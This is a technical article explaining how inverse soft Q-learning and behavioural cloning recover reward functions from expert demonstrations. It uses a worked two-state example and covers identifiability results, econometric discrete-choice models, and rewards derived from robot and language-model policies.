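# Recovering a reward function from recorded expert demonstrations: inverse Q-learning compared with behavioural cloning

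## Demonstrations, policies, rewards and soft Q-functions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from a record of someone's decisions, a reward function that would explain them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Ng and Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They thought solving it could help a machine learn a skill from someone who already has it, or help a scientist find out what a person or an animal is optimising.

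Behavioural cloning is a simpler alternative that skips the reward and uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each situation. It is only partly true, though often claimed, that inverse methods, especially those that learn a Q-function (a table of how good each action is in each situation), recover something about the expert that cloning cannot. Identifying the true part requires careful definitions.

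Demonstrations come from many settings. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) mentions workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments, and expert drivers in traffic. In one of the best-known cases, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) used twelve weeks of GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, to try to work out what the drivers cared about when choosing a route.

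### The decision process and the log

Such a problem is usually described as a Markov decision process. At each step the expert is in a state s and takes an action a. The world then moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. For the taxis, Ziebart and colleagues used more than 300,000 road segments as states and the turns at the next intersection as actions.

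A reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each action in each state. For a driver it might be minus the cost of the time, fuel and stress that a stretch of road involves. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts: a reward t steps away enters the total with weight γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its face value. (Economists usually write β for the same quantity.)

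A policy π(a|s) is a rule for acting, written as the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy for a long time produces a characteristic pattern of visits, and the occupancy measure records that pattern, with early visits weighted more heavily than late ones:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γ^t · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries of the occupancy measure ρ add up to one. A policy's expected discounted reward is the average of r(s,a) under ρ, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected discounted reward under any reward function.

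The data are a fixed list of triples (s, a, s'), where s is the expert's state, a is the action the expert took, and s' is the state that followed. The list contains no rewards. "Offline" means that the learner has only this list, so it cannot query the expert about states that are not in it or try actions to see where they lead.

### A two-state example

Most of what follows uses a small problem with two states, A and B, and two actions. "Wait" keeps the expert in the current state and "move" switches to the other one, both deterministically. The discount factor is 0.9. The expert waits with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B.

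The process starts in A with probability 5/7 and in B with probability 2/7. This is the stationary distribution of the expert's policy, so these probabilities stay the same at every step. The expert moves from A to B with probability 1/5 and from B to A with probability 1/2, and the two flows balance because 5/7 × 1/5 and 2/7 × 1/2 both equal 1/7.

| State | Action | Next state | Expert's probability | Share of the log |
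|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wait | A | 0.8 | 4/7 |
| A | move | B | 0.2 | 1/7 |
| B | wait | B | 0.5 | 1/7 |
| B | move | A | 0.5 | 1/7 |

Since the distribution of visits doesn't change over time, the last column is also the expert's occupancy measure. A log of 7,000 transitions would hold about 4,000 waits in A and about 1,000 of each of the other three state-action pairs. Every action appears in every state, which makes this log much easier to learn from than real data.

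### Copying the choices and explaining them

Cloning finds the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable by maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs. In the example, this means counting how often the expert takes each action in each state, and with enough data these frequencies settle at 0.8 and 0.5. With a large state space, a neural network replaces the counting, but the objective stays the same. The objective doesn't use the next states s', and Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) object in *IQ-Learn* that cloning therefore ignores the sequential nature of the problem.

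The inverse task can mean finding any reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly so, or, more strictly, finding the expert's own reward. The difference matters because many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, state the stricter task as finding the function with the smallest mean squared error against the true r, averaged over the states and actions that the expert visits. They leave out states the expert never reaches because the log has no data on them. They also observe that machine learning researchers have mostly been content with a set of compatible rewards, whereas economists want the exact function so that they can simulate what people would do under a different price or rule.

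### Why researchers assume a noisy expert

People in the same recorded state make different choices, which a model cannot explain if it assumes that the expert simply maximises expected discounted reward. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one action is nearly always strictly best in each state, so a maximiser would take the same action on every visit. Any other action would have probability zero, and observing it even once would rule out the proposed reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the subject across machine learning and economics, calls this problem statistical degeneracy.

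If the expert mixes actions because they tie, the action frequencies in the two-state example carry no information about the reward. The expert mixes in both states, so the actions would have to tie exactly in both, and a tie is as compatible with an 80:20 split as with 50:50. A reward of zero everywhere would then explain the log perfectly, and Ziebart and colleagues use this same case to show that the problem has no single answer.

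So most researchers assume an expert who chooses better actions more often, but not always:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σₐ' exp Q(s,a')

Here Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and the sum runs over all the actions available in s. The formula is called the softmax, logit or Boltzmann policy. If one action's Q exceeds another's by 1, the expert takes it e ≈ 2.7 times as often; if by 3, about 20 times as often. The expert therefore makes a mistake less often the more value it loses, and the relative frequencies of actions in a state measure the differences in their Q-values.

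This assumption is still the usual one. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), a method for offline data, assumes an expert policy of exactly this form. One exception is *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which replaces the formula with a bound on how far each demonstrator may fall short of the optimum. A looser bound allows more reward functions.

### The soft Bellman equation

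The softmax formula requires a choice of Q-function. An expert whose actions are noisy now will presumably act noisily later too, so the value of an action should account for that future noise, as it does in a soft Q-function.

They come from a modified objective, in which the expert maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards and policy entropies over all steps. Entropy, −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how spread out the choices are in a state (logarithms are natural throughout). It is zero when the expert always chooses the same action there. For the expert in the example, it is 0.50 in state A and 0.69 in state B, which is the maximum for two actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) defines the soft Q-function for this objective as the immediate reward plus the expected discounted sum of all later rewards and entropies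 under the optimal policy. It excludes the entropy of the present choice because the present action is already fixed in Q(s,a).

To find that policy, take one state and treat its Q-values as known. The expert picks probabilities π(a|s) to maximise Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) plus the entropy. Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, makes log π(a|s) equal to Q(s,a) minus a constant, and that is the softmax formula again. Substituting it back gives the best attainable total, the soft value of the state:

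V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Suppose two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1. The expert takes the better one 73 per cent of the time, so the average Q is 1.73. Adding the policy's entropy of 0.58 gives V = 2.31, whereas an ordinary maximum would give 2. Kang notes that the log-sum-exp always lies between the maximum and the maximum plus the log of the number of actions, so it acts as a smooth approximation to the maximum.

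Since V(s') is the value of arriving in s', the soft Q-function satisfies

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

where the expectation runs over the next states that can follow s and a. This is the soft Bellman equation. For any bounded reward and any γ below 1 it has exactly one bounded solution, and an algorithm can find it by starting from an arbitrary Q and applying the right-hand side over and over; Kang proves that the error shrinks by a factor of at least γ each time. The softmax formula also takes a shorter form, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). The right-hand side is the soft advantage of the action, which is how much better or worse it is than the state's overall value.

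Using an ordinary, "hard" Q inside the softmax can give equally good routes different probabilities. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead from one place to another, and two of them share their first stretch of road. With hard Q-values, the driver sees two equally good first moves and splits evenly between them, so the separate route gets 50 per cent of the traffic and the other two get 25 per cent each. With soft values, each route gets a third, because the shared stretch leads to a fork with two good options, which raises its soft value by log 2 (ignoring discounting). Some methods do use hard Q-values, including the Bayesian approach that Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007. Rawat and Rust interpret the hard version as a model of an expert who makes errors but plans as though there would be none.

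The entropy term can also have a weight, usually called the temperature. As the temperature falls to zero, V becomes the ordinary maximum and the expert stops making mistakes. As it grows, the expert's choices approach uniformly random ones. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that the temperature can be absorbed into the reward, because doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves the behaviour unchanged. The formulas above follow the usual convention of setting the temperature to 1, so rewards are measured in units of the expert's noise.

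### The same model in econometrics

Economists had reached these equations two decades earlier by a different route. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace old engines. Rust modelled the decisions as optimal given everything Zurcher could see. Some of that information was missing from the data, so under this model his decisions look random to an outsider even though they are not. Models of this type are called dynamic discrete choice models.

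In the formal version, the payoff of an action is r(s,a) + ε(a), where the decision-maker observes the shock ε(a) but the researcher does not. The shocks are independent across actions and over time, and they follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many draws. The decision-maker takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). The largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same spread is also a Gumbel variable. If the shocks have mean zero and unit scale, the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a) has mean log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), and the probability of choosing action a is exp Q(s,a) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all actions. These are the soft value and the softmax policy, derived without using entropy.

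In *Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences* (2015), a study of herders' movements in Ethiopia, Ermon and colleagues proved that dynamic discrete choice models generalise the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues. Kang shows that the two models correspond exactly when the discrete choice model has mean-zero, unit-scale Gumbel shocks and the maximum-entropy model has an entropy weight of 1. The same reward and discount factor then produce the same Q, policy and distribution over logs in both, so no number of (s, a, s') triples can distinguish them. If the shocks have some other mean, every Q-value shifts by the same constant and the policy does not change.

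The two accounts differ in how they describe the expert. On the economists' account, Zurcher never makes a mistake, and the entropy term is the average benefit of being able to act on information that nobody recorded. On the other account, the expert likes variety for its own sake. Rawat and Rust, writing as economists, doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies. They also call the economists' Gumbel assumption restrictive and say that its appeal is largely computational, since normally distributed shocks give no closed formula. Assuming that the shocks are independent over time is also a strong assumption, because a driver whose bad mood lasts all afternoon violates it.

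### From Q back to the reward

Either way, the soft Bellman equation can be turned around:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')]

Garg and colleagues call the map from Q to r the inverse soft Bellman operator. It lets their algorithm, IQ-Learn, search over Q-functions instead of rewards. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain compute the reward with the same formula, as does *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026), which first recovers Q and V and then computes the reward. Ordinary Q-learning builds a Q-function from observed rewards, whereas inverse Q-learning infers the Q-function from the expert's choices and then computes the reward from it.

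The transitions, which cloning ignored, enter through the expectation over s'. In the two-state example each action has only one possible outcome, so the expectation drops out and the whole problem is four lines long:

r(A, wait) = Q(A, wait) − 0.9 V(A)

r(A, move) = Q(A, move) − 0.9 V(B)

r(B, wait) = Q(B, wait) − 0.9 V(B)

r(B, move) = Q(B, move) − 0.9 V(A)

Given the four Q-values, we could compute both V's and then all four rewards. But the log gives only two independent numbers about the expert, the 0.8 and the 0.5.

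## What behavioural cloning recovers, and the reward already inside it

Those two numbers are what cloning estimates. Its loss is the average surprise of the expert's recorded actions under a candidate policy π:

L(π) = −E[log π(a|s)]

With unlimited data, this loss is the entropy of the expert's own choices plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's policy and the candidate, averaged over the states the expert visits. The entropy does not depend on the candidate. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. So the candidate with the lowest loss is the expert's policy in every state the expert visits.

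In the two-state example, the lowest possible loss is 0.555. A policy that flips a fair coin in both states has a loss of 0.693. The whole gap of 0.138 comes from state A, because the expert also flips a fair coin in B.

The behavioural cloning loss does not constrain the policy in states outside the log, where a network's output depends on its architecture and training. The loss also does not use the next states, so shuffling the s' column of the log would not change the cloned policy.

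### One free number per state

A neural network that clones an expert usually outputs a score f(s,a), called a logit, for each action and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula. Adding the same number to every logit in a state changes none of the probabilities. Logits of 1.39 and 0 reproduce the expert's 80:20 split in A, and so do logits of 101.39 and 100. Both pairs give the same loss, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

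The Q-values in the softmax policy have the same freedom. As Kang shows, adding a number c to every Q-value in a state raises the soft value V(s) by exactly c, so the soft advantage, log π(a|s), doesn't change. Cloning recovers the soft advantage for every action in every visited state, but not V(s). The example has four unknown Q-values, and cloning gives only the difference between the two Q-values in each state, which leaves V(A) and V(B) undetermined.

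### A reward that fits any policy

The simplest way to fill the gap is to set every soft value to zero, which means taking Q(s,a) = log π(a|s). This is consistent, because the probabilities in a state sum to one and V(s) is then log 1 = 0. The inverse soft Bellman operator now gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γ · 0 = log π(a|s)

The logarithm of the cloned policy is already a reward function that explains the data. Van der Laan and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, prove that this reward satisfies the soft Bellman equation and that no other reward gives the recorded actions a higher likelihood. They note that Fu, Luo and Levine made a related observation in 2018 but did not use it for estimation.

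In the example, the rewards are −0.22 for waiting in A, −1.61 for moving from A, and −0.69 for either action in B. The expert's average reward in A is 0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × (−1.61) = −0.50, which cancels the entropy of the expert's choice there, 0.50. In B, the average reward of −0.69 likewise cancels the entropy of 0.69. Every state is therefore worth zero to this expert, so which state an action leads to doesn't affect the expert's choice.

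Behavioural cloning also yields a reward, contrary to the claim that only inverse Q-learning does, because anyone with a cloned policy can take its logarithm. But finding a reward is not much of an achievement. The construction works for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, even one filled in with random numbers, under any transitions and any discount factor. The existence of a reward that explains an expert's behaviour is therefore no evidence that the expert was pursuing anything.

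If the expert never takes an action, its estimated probability can be zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Van der Laan and colleagues clip the estimated probabilities at 0.01 in their simulations, which limits the penalty to about −4.6. A floor of 0.001 would limit it to about −6.9, and the data provide little basis for choosing between the two floors.

### Immediate reward and future value

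What log π lacks becomes clear when the soft Bellman equation is written in terms of it:

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] − V(s)

Cloning recovers the left-hand side of the equation. The right-hand side combines an action's immediate reward with the future reward it makes possible, and as Kang observes, the expert's behaviour doesn't directly show how much each contributes to the action's appeal. Setting V to zero attributes all of that appeal to the immediate reward.

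Suppose instead that V(A) is 5 and V(B) is 0. The four equations from the end of the last section then give a very different reward for the same behaviour:

| State | Action | Expert's probability | Reward if V(A) = V(B) = 0 | Reward if V(A) = 5, V(B) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wait | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| A | move | 0.2 | −1.61 | 3.39 |
| B | wait | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| B | move | 0.5 | −0.69 | −5.19 |

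Under the first reward, the expert seldom leaves A because that action has a low reward. Under the second, leaving A has the highest reward of any action in the problem, but the expert usually stays because leaving leads to B, and returning from B is heavily penalised. A researcher would draw opposite conclusions from the two columns about whether the expert likes leaving A.

The error can be large. Van der Laan and colleagues simulated an expert with five actions and a known reward, across 100 random seeds. The log of the estimated policy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the true reward. When they combined the same policy estimate with the transitions and the knowledge that one action's reward was zero, the correlation rose to 0.72.

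### Ranking policies without the true reward

None of this matters for comparing the values of policies. Van der Laan and colleagues also prove that log π gives the same difference in value between any two policies, from any starting state, as the expert's true reward. This assumes that the expert follows the softmax model and that the transitions and the discount factor stay the same.

Any reward that fits the data differs from log π by a term of the form c(s) − γ E[c(s')], where c is some function of the state. When these terms are discounted and summed along a trajectory, the amount subtracted at each step is, in expectation, added back at the next, leaving only c of the starting state. The term therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount.

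The two rewards in the table illustrate this. Starting from A, waiting forever is worth −2.23 under the first reward and 2.77 under the second, while moving at every step is worth −11.75 and −6.75. Both values are higher by 5, which is V(A), under the second reward, so waiting is better by 9.52 in either case.

So log π can be used for planning as well as copying. In B, the cloned policy waits half the time because the expert does. A planner that knows the transitions and maximises the discounted sum of log π would always move from B to A and then stay there. Starting from A, this policy's value under that reward is 3.25 higher than the expert's. The planner chooses it by taking the next states into account, since less reward is lost in A than in B.

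These values count only the reward. Whether a policy that always waits in A improves on the expert depends on why the expert's choices vary. If the variation consists of mistakes, removing it is a gain. But if the expert was responding to information missing from the log, as in Rust's model of Harold Zurcher, the policy ignores that information.

Exact recovery is necessary when the transitions or the discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward. For comparing policies in the environment that produced the log, a good clone and a way of evaluating policies are enough. The clone must be accurate even for rare actions, because getting an action's probability wrong by a factor of two shifts its reward by 0.69, whether the true probability is 0.2 or 0.0002. A policy that takes the action often accumulates that error each time.

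### Improving a cloned robot policy

Some roboticists use the clone's own reward to improve the clone. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, start by cloning the demonstrations and then define the reward as

r(s,a) = α (log π(a|s) − log p(a|s))

where α is a temperature and p is a prior policy that chooses uniformly among the actions. In the two-state example with α = 1, this adds log 2 to every entry, giving 0.47 and −0.92 in A and zero for both actions in B. An action earns a positive reward if the expert takes it more often than chance would suggest. The algorithm freezes this reward and runs soft reinforcement learning with it, starting from the clone.

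The clone is already soft-optimal for its own reward, so reinforcement learning at the original temperature would not improve it. Watson and colleagues therefore lower the temperature, which moves the policy towards that of the noise-free planner above. They also penalise the policy for moving away from the clone, because they found that policies diverged without this penalty.

The method depends on the clone falling back to the uniform prior in unfamiliar states. The reward there is then zero, while expert-like actions in familiar states earn a positive reward, so the learner has an incentive to return to the demonstrated states. This addresses the tendency of small cloning errors to compound. Ordinary networks don't fall back to the prior, and often extrapolate to the most extreme action available. Watson and colleagues therefore designed a network that approximately falls back to it, using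 a wide final layer of periodic functions.

They first tested the idea in small grid-like problems with known transitions, which need no approximation. In one with several goals, the expert scored 0.266, the improved policy 0.257, IQ-Learn 0.244 and the cloned policy 0.200. On simulated tasks with a 27-dimensional robot hand, the method matched or beat cloning. Starting IQ-Learn from a cloned policy helped little, because its randomly initialised reward quickly destroyed what the policy had learned.

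In tasks that end when the robot succeeds, the robot could earn more by delaying success, because the reward was typically positive. Adding a positive constant to every reward was harmless in the two-state example, and in a process that never ends it raises the value of all policies equally. In tasks that end on success, however, it favours slower policies. Watson and colleagues fixed the problem by subtracting an upper bound from the reward, so that no step earns a positive reward.

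Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, later applied the approach to a much larger model, pi-0.5, which is pretrained for robot control. They kept pi-0.5 frozen, cloned the demonstrations into a smaller network, and averaged the two models' actions. Only the smaller network supplied the reward. On a simulated threading task, the success rate rose from 14 to 92 per cent. On a real robot that had to push a cube along a track, the method's success rate was close to perfect after about 28 minutes of practice, while pi-0.5 reached only about 50 per cent when given the same amount of extra data in the form of human demonstrations. Performance on a long assembly task hardly improved.

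These results support using log π as a training signal, but they are weak evidence of what the demonstrators wanted. Watson and colleagues state that they aren't trying to learn the true reward. Scherer and colleagues point out that the method also reinforces bad habits in the demonstrations, such as hesitation. Most of the gains also relied on the robot's own trials, which an offline learner can't have. When Watson and colleagues replaced those trials with a second fixed dataset, no method they tested solved the tasks from a few demonstrations.

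### Rewards from language-model logits

Language models are cloned policies on a very large scale. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition appends that token. Training a model to predict the next token of human text minimises exactly the behavioural cloning loss.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, use this to extract a reward from a trained model. Developers normally train a separate reward model on human comparisons between responses, which is expensive. Li, Xu and colleagues instead treat the logits as soft Q-values and apply the inverse soft Bellman operator with γ = 1. Since each token leads to exactly one next state, the reward for a token is

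r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s') = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s')

To score a whole response, add up these rewards. Every intermediate V appears twice, once with a minus sign when the text arrives at that state and once with a plus sign when it leaves, so only the two ends remain:

total reward = log π(response | prompt) + V(start) − V(end)

The first term is the log-likelihood of the response, which training does determine. It doesn't determine the other two, because each can shift with the free number in the logits. V(start) depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of any comparison between two responses to the same prompt. V(end) is more troublesome, since different responses end in different states. Li, Xu and colleagues remove it by assumption, setting all Q-values after the last step to zero. (Strictly, that makes V(end) the log of the vocabulary size, but this is the same for every response and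 cancels.)

The assumption is reasonable if nothing of value happens after the response ends. But the resulting reward only ranks responses to a given prompt by the probability the model assigns them. This ranking measures quality only if human writers follow the softmax model, producing good text more often than bad, with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Under this reward, a popular misconception would outrank a correct statement that few people write down. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that training on it could amplify a model's existing biases.

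They do prove a guarantee for pairwise comparisons. The error in the predicted preference is at most half the number of tokens in the response times the largest gap in log-probability between the model and the expert, over all tokens and contexts. This bound is weak for long responses. With 500 tokens and a gap of 0.01, it is 2.5, but the error can never exceed 1.

The empirical results are more encouraging. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2 per cent, against 70.1 for the best of four purpose-trained reward models. It scored 91.2 on safety and 84.7 on chat, but 56.7 on mathematics and 53.2 on code, not far above guessing. Reinforcement learning on its own reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. Since the reward is essentially log-likelihood,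 a natural explanation is that training concentrated the model on answers to which it already assigned high probability. Li, Xu and colleagues show that repeating the process with the improved model's reward would bring no further gain.

Log-likelihood also favours short responses, because every extra token adds zero or a negative number. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, counter this by subtracting the log-probability that the same model gave each token halfway through fine-tuning. In one example, they altered a correct calculation of overtime pay, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit. Training on this reward improved four language models on instruction-following tests. However, the subtraction makes the reward favour text that became more likely during the second half of training, which isn't the same as text the demonstrators valued.

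There is also evidence against relying on a model's probabilities as a reward. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares rewards computed from token probabilities with rewards from a dedicated output layer, which developers can train on the same data with the same loss. The probability-based rewards tend to generalise worse, and the paper's explanation is that they depend more on superficial features of the tokens.

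The rewards of individual tokens are less well determined than their total. Take a response of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and let V be 12 at the start and 0 at the end. If V is 15 after the first token, the two tokens earn −3.69 and 13.39. If it is 5, they earn 6.31 and 3.39. The total is 9.70 in both cases, but the first token looks like a mistake in the first case and the better of the two tokens in the second. *LC-ERD* (2026) nevertheless equates a language model's logits with the soft Q-function, arguing that next-token prediction and offline inverse reinforcement learning have the same set of optimal solutions. The two do share that set, but it includes every version of the logits made by adding an arbitrary number to all the logits in each context, and each version assigns different rewards to the tokens.

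## Which rewards the demonstrations can and cannot tell apart

Each reward found so far for the two-state expert came from choosing V(A) and V(B) and applying the inverse soft Bellman operator. With the transitions and discount factor fixed, every reward that explains the expert's policy comes from some choice of soft values, and any two such rewards differ by potential shaping.

Potential shaping adds a term of the form c(s) − γ E[c(s')] to a reward. This is the same term that left comparisons between policies unaffected in the previous section. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 as a way for designers to modify a reward without changing which policies are optimal.

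### The shaping theorem

Hold the transitions and γ fixed. Two rewards r₁ and r₂ have the same soft-optimal policy if and only if there is a function c such that, for every state and action,

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = c(s) − γ E[c(s')]

In 2002, Magnac and Thesmar proved this for dynamic discrete choice models. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the corresponding result for experts who maximise reward plus entropy. Both directions of the proof are short.

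Suppose first that the rewards differ by shaping, and let Q₂ and V₂ be the soft values under r₂. Following Kang, try Q₂ + c as the soft Q-function for r₁. Adding c(s) to every Q-value in a state adds c(s) to its soft value, so the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for r₁ is

r₁(s,a) + γ E[V₂(s') + c(s')] = r₂(s,a) + c(s) + γ E[V₂(s')] = Q₂(s,a) + c(s)

The function we tried, Q₂ + c, is the equation's only bounded solution. The soft advantage is therefore (Q₂ + c) − (V₂ + c) = Q₂ − V₂, the same as before, so the policy doesn't change.

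Now suppose that the two policies agree. The log-probability of an action equals its soft advantage, so

r₁(s,a) + γ E[V₁(s')] − V₁(s) = r₂(s,a) + γ E[V₂(s')] − V₂(s)

Moving the values to one side gives r₁ − r₂ = [V₁(s) − V₂(s)] − γ E[V₁(s') − V₂(s')], which is shaping with c = V₁ − V₂.

Cao and colleagues put the result in a form that is useful for computation. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal with v as its soft value:

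r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theorem to continuous states and actions in problems with a fixed number of steps, so the ambiguity also arises outside small tabular problems.

### One missing number per state

Counting parameters also shows that the demonstrations leave one number per state undetermined. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward has |S||A| entries, but the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The difference is |S|. Adding actions reduces the fraction of the reward that is undetermined but not the number of undetermined values, and more data from the same expert reduces neither.

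The two-state example has four rewards and two known numbers. In terms of the two unknown soft values, the rewards are

r(A, wait) = −0.22 + 0.1 V(A)

r(A, move) = −1.61 + V(A) − 0.9 V(B)

r(B, wait) = −0.69 + 0.1 V(B)

r(B, move) = −0.69 + V(B) − 0.9 V(A)

The two missing numbers are not equally important. Raising both soft values by 10 only adds 1 to every reward, which is harmless here. The gap V(A) − V(B) matters much more, as a comparison of the two actions in each state shows:

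r(A, wait) − r(A, move) = 1.39 − 0.9 [V(A) − V(B)]

r(B, wait) − r(B, move) = 0.9 [V(A) − V(B)]

We can't tell from the log whether leaving A has a higher or lower immediate reward than staying there. Leaving has the higher reward if A's value exceeds B's by more than 1.54, and the lower reward if the gap is smaller.

But the two lines add up to 1.39 whatever the gap is. The log determines the sum, over the two states, of the reward given up by moving instead of waiting, but not how that sum divides between them. In the previous section's table, the first column of rewards divides it into 1.39 and 0, and the second into −3.11 and 4.50.

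The second number that the log determines is the difference in value between two longer plans. Moving from A to B and waiting there forever is worth r(A, move) + 9 r(B, wait), while waiting in A forever is worth 10 r(A, wait). Under every reward that fits the log, the first plan is worth 5.62 less than the second. These two numbers, or any equivalent pair, are all that can be learned about the four rewards from this expert's choices.

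The ambiguity comes from actions that lead to different distributions of next states, so in a larger problem some individual reward differences may be identifiable. If two actions in a state lead to the same distribution of next states, the terms in V cancel, and the log of the ratio of their probabilities is the difference in their rewards. For example, a shopper choosing between two equally durable kettles ends up in the same position either way, so the choice reflects only the immediate payoffs.

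### An expert who never makes mistakes

These results rely on the expert's noise. Suppose instead that the expert always waits in A and always moves from B, and that both actions are exactly optimal in the ordinary sense. A reward then fits if it satisfies two inequalities:

r(A, move) + 0.9 r(B, move) ≤ 1.9 r(A, wait)

r(B, wait) ≤ 0.1 r(B, move) + 0.9 r(A, wait)

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies both, and so does a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for anything else. The second reward still fits after a small change to any or all of its four entries. The rewards that fit the perfect expert fill a four-dimensional region, whereas those that fit the noisy expert form a plane inside the four-dimensional space.

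Cao and colleagues go too far in allowing the reward for the expert's action to be any positive number in each state. If waiting in A earned 0.001 and moving from B earned 1,000, an optimal agent would move back and forth between the two states to keep collecting the larger reward, instead of waiting in A. Even so, the demonstrations rule out very few reward functions. In 2000, Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the expert's policy as far as possible from the alternatives. This yields a single answer, but the expert's behaviour gives no reason to think it is the right one.

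The noisy expert reveals more because, under the softmax formula, we can estimate how much reward a mistake loses from how often the expert makes it. If the formula doesn't describe the expert correctly, these estimates will be wrong.

### Scale

With the temperature set to 1, the data determine the reward only in units of the expert's noise. If the two-state expert is twice as noisy as assumed (a temperature of 2), the total penalty for moving is 2.77 instead of 1.39.

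Demonstrations cannot separate the scale of a person's reward from the temperature, which sets how random their choices are, so they cannot show whether one person cares more than another. A physician who chooses one treatment 80 per cent of the time may have a weak preference and choose carefully, or a strong preference and choose carelessly. Ratios within one person's reward are safer because the temperature cancels. If a driver's reward includes both tolls and minutes, the ratio of the two weights gives a value of time in money.

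### The discount factor

The expert's choices also do not show how much the expert cares about the future. The reward log π, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call the myopic reward, fits the policy under any γ, including γ = 0, so demonstrations from a patient expert are also consistent with an expert who ignores the future.

Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, report that most economic studies assume a discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99, while studies that estimate it often find lower values. By their count, learning both the reward and the discount factor requires at least one restriction per state, plus one more, so the two-state example would need at least three.

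The discount factor γ is easier to identify if some variable changes the expert's prospects but not the current reward. If the expert's choices respond to this variable, the expert must care about the future, and the size of the response gives information about γ. More formally, Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, assume that the reward is the same at two different state-action pairs. This narrows γ to a discrete set, which can still contain several values because the prospects also depend on γ, so the equation for γ can have more than one solution. If choices do not respond to the variable, the expert may be myopic, or the prospects may not differ in a way that matters to the expert.

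Hao and colleagues use weaker restrictions that often follow from economic theory, such as the assumption that payoffs rise with market profitability. They apply these restrictions to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For farmers who partly rotate their crops, planting corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time, the profitability assumption implies a yearly discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848, entirely below the range that most studies assume.

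### Unvisited states and chance outcomes

The demonstrations also don't determine the reward for state-action pairs the expert never visits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by shaping plus arbitrary changes on state-action pairs with probability zero. A softmax expert eventually tries every action, so with unlimited data the only such pairs are in states that no sequence of actions can reach. If the two-state problem had a third state C that could not be reached from A or B, C's rewards could be anything.

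A perfect expert leaves more states unvisited, including some within reach. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the rewards in those states can vary greatly, within limits, without changing the expert's behaviour. For example, an optimal expert who starts in A and always waits there never sees B, but the rewards in B can't be high enough to make going there worthwhile.

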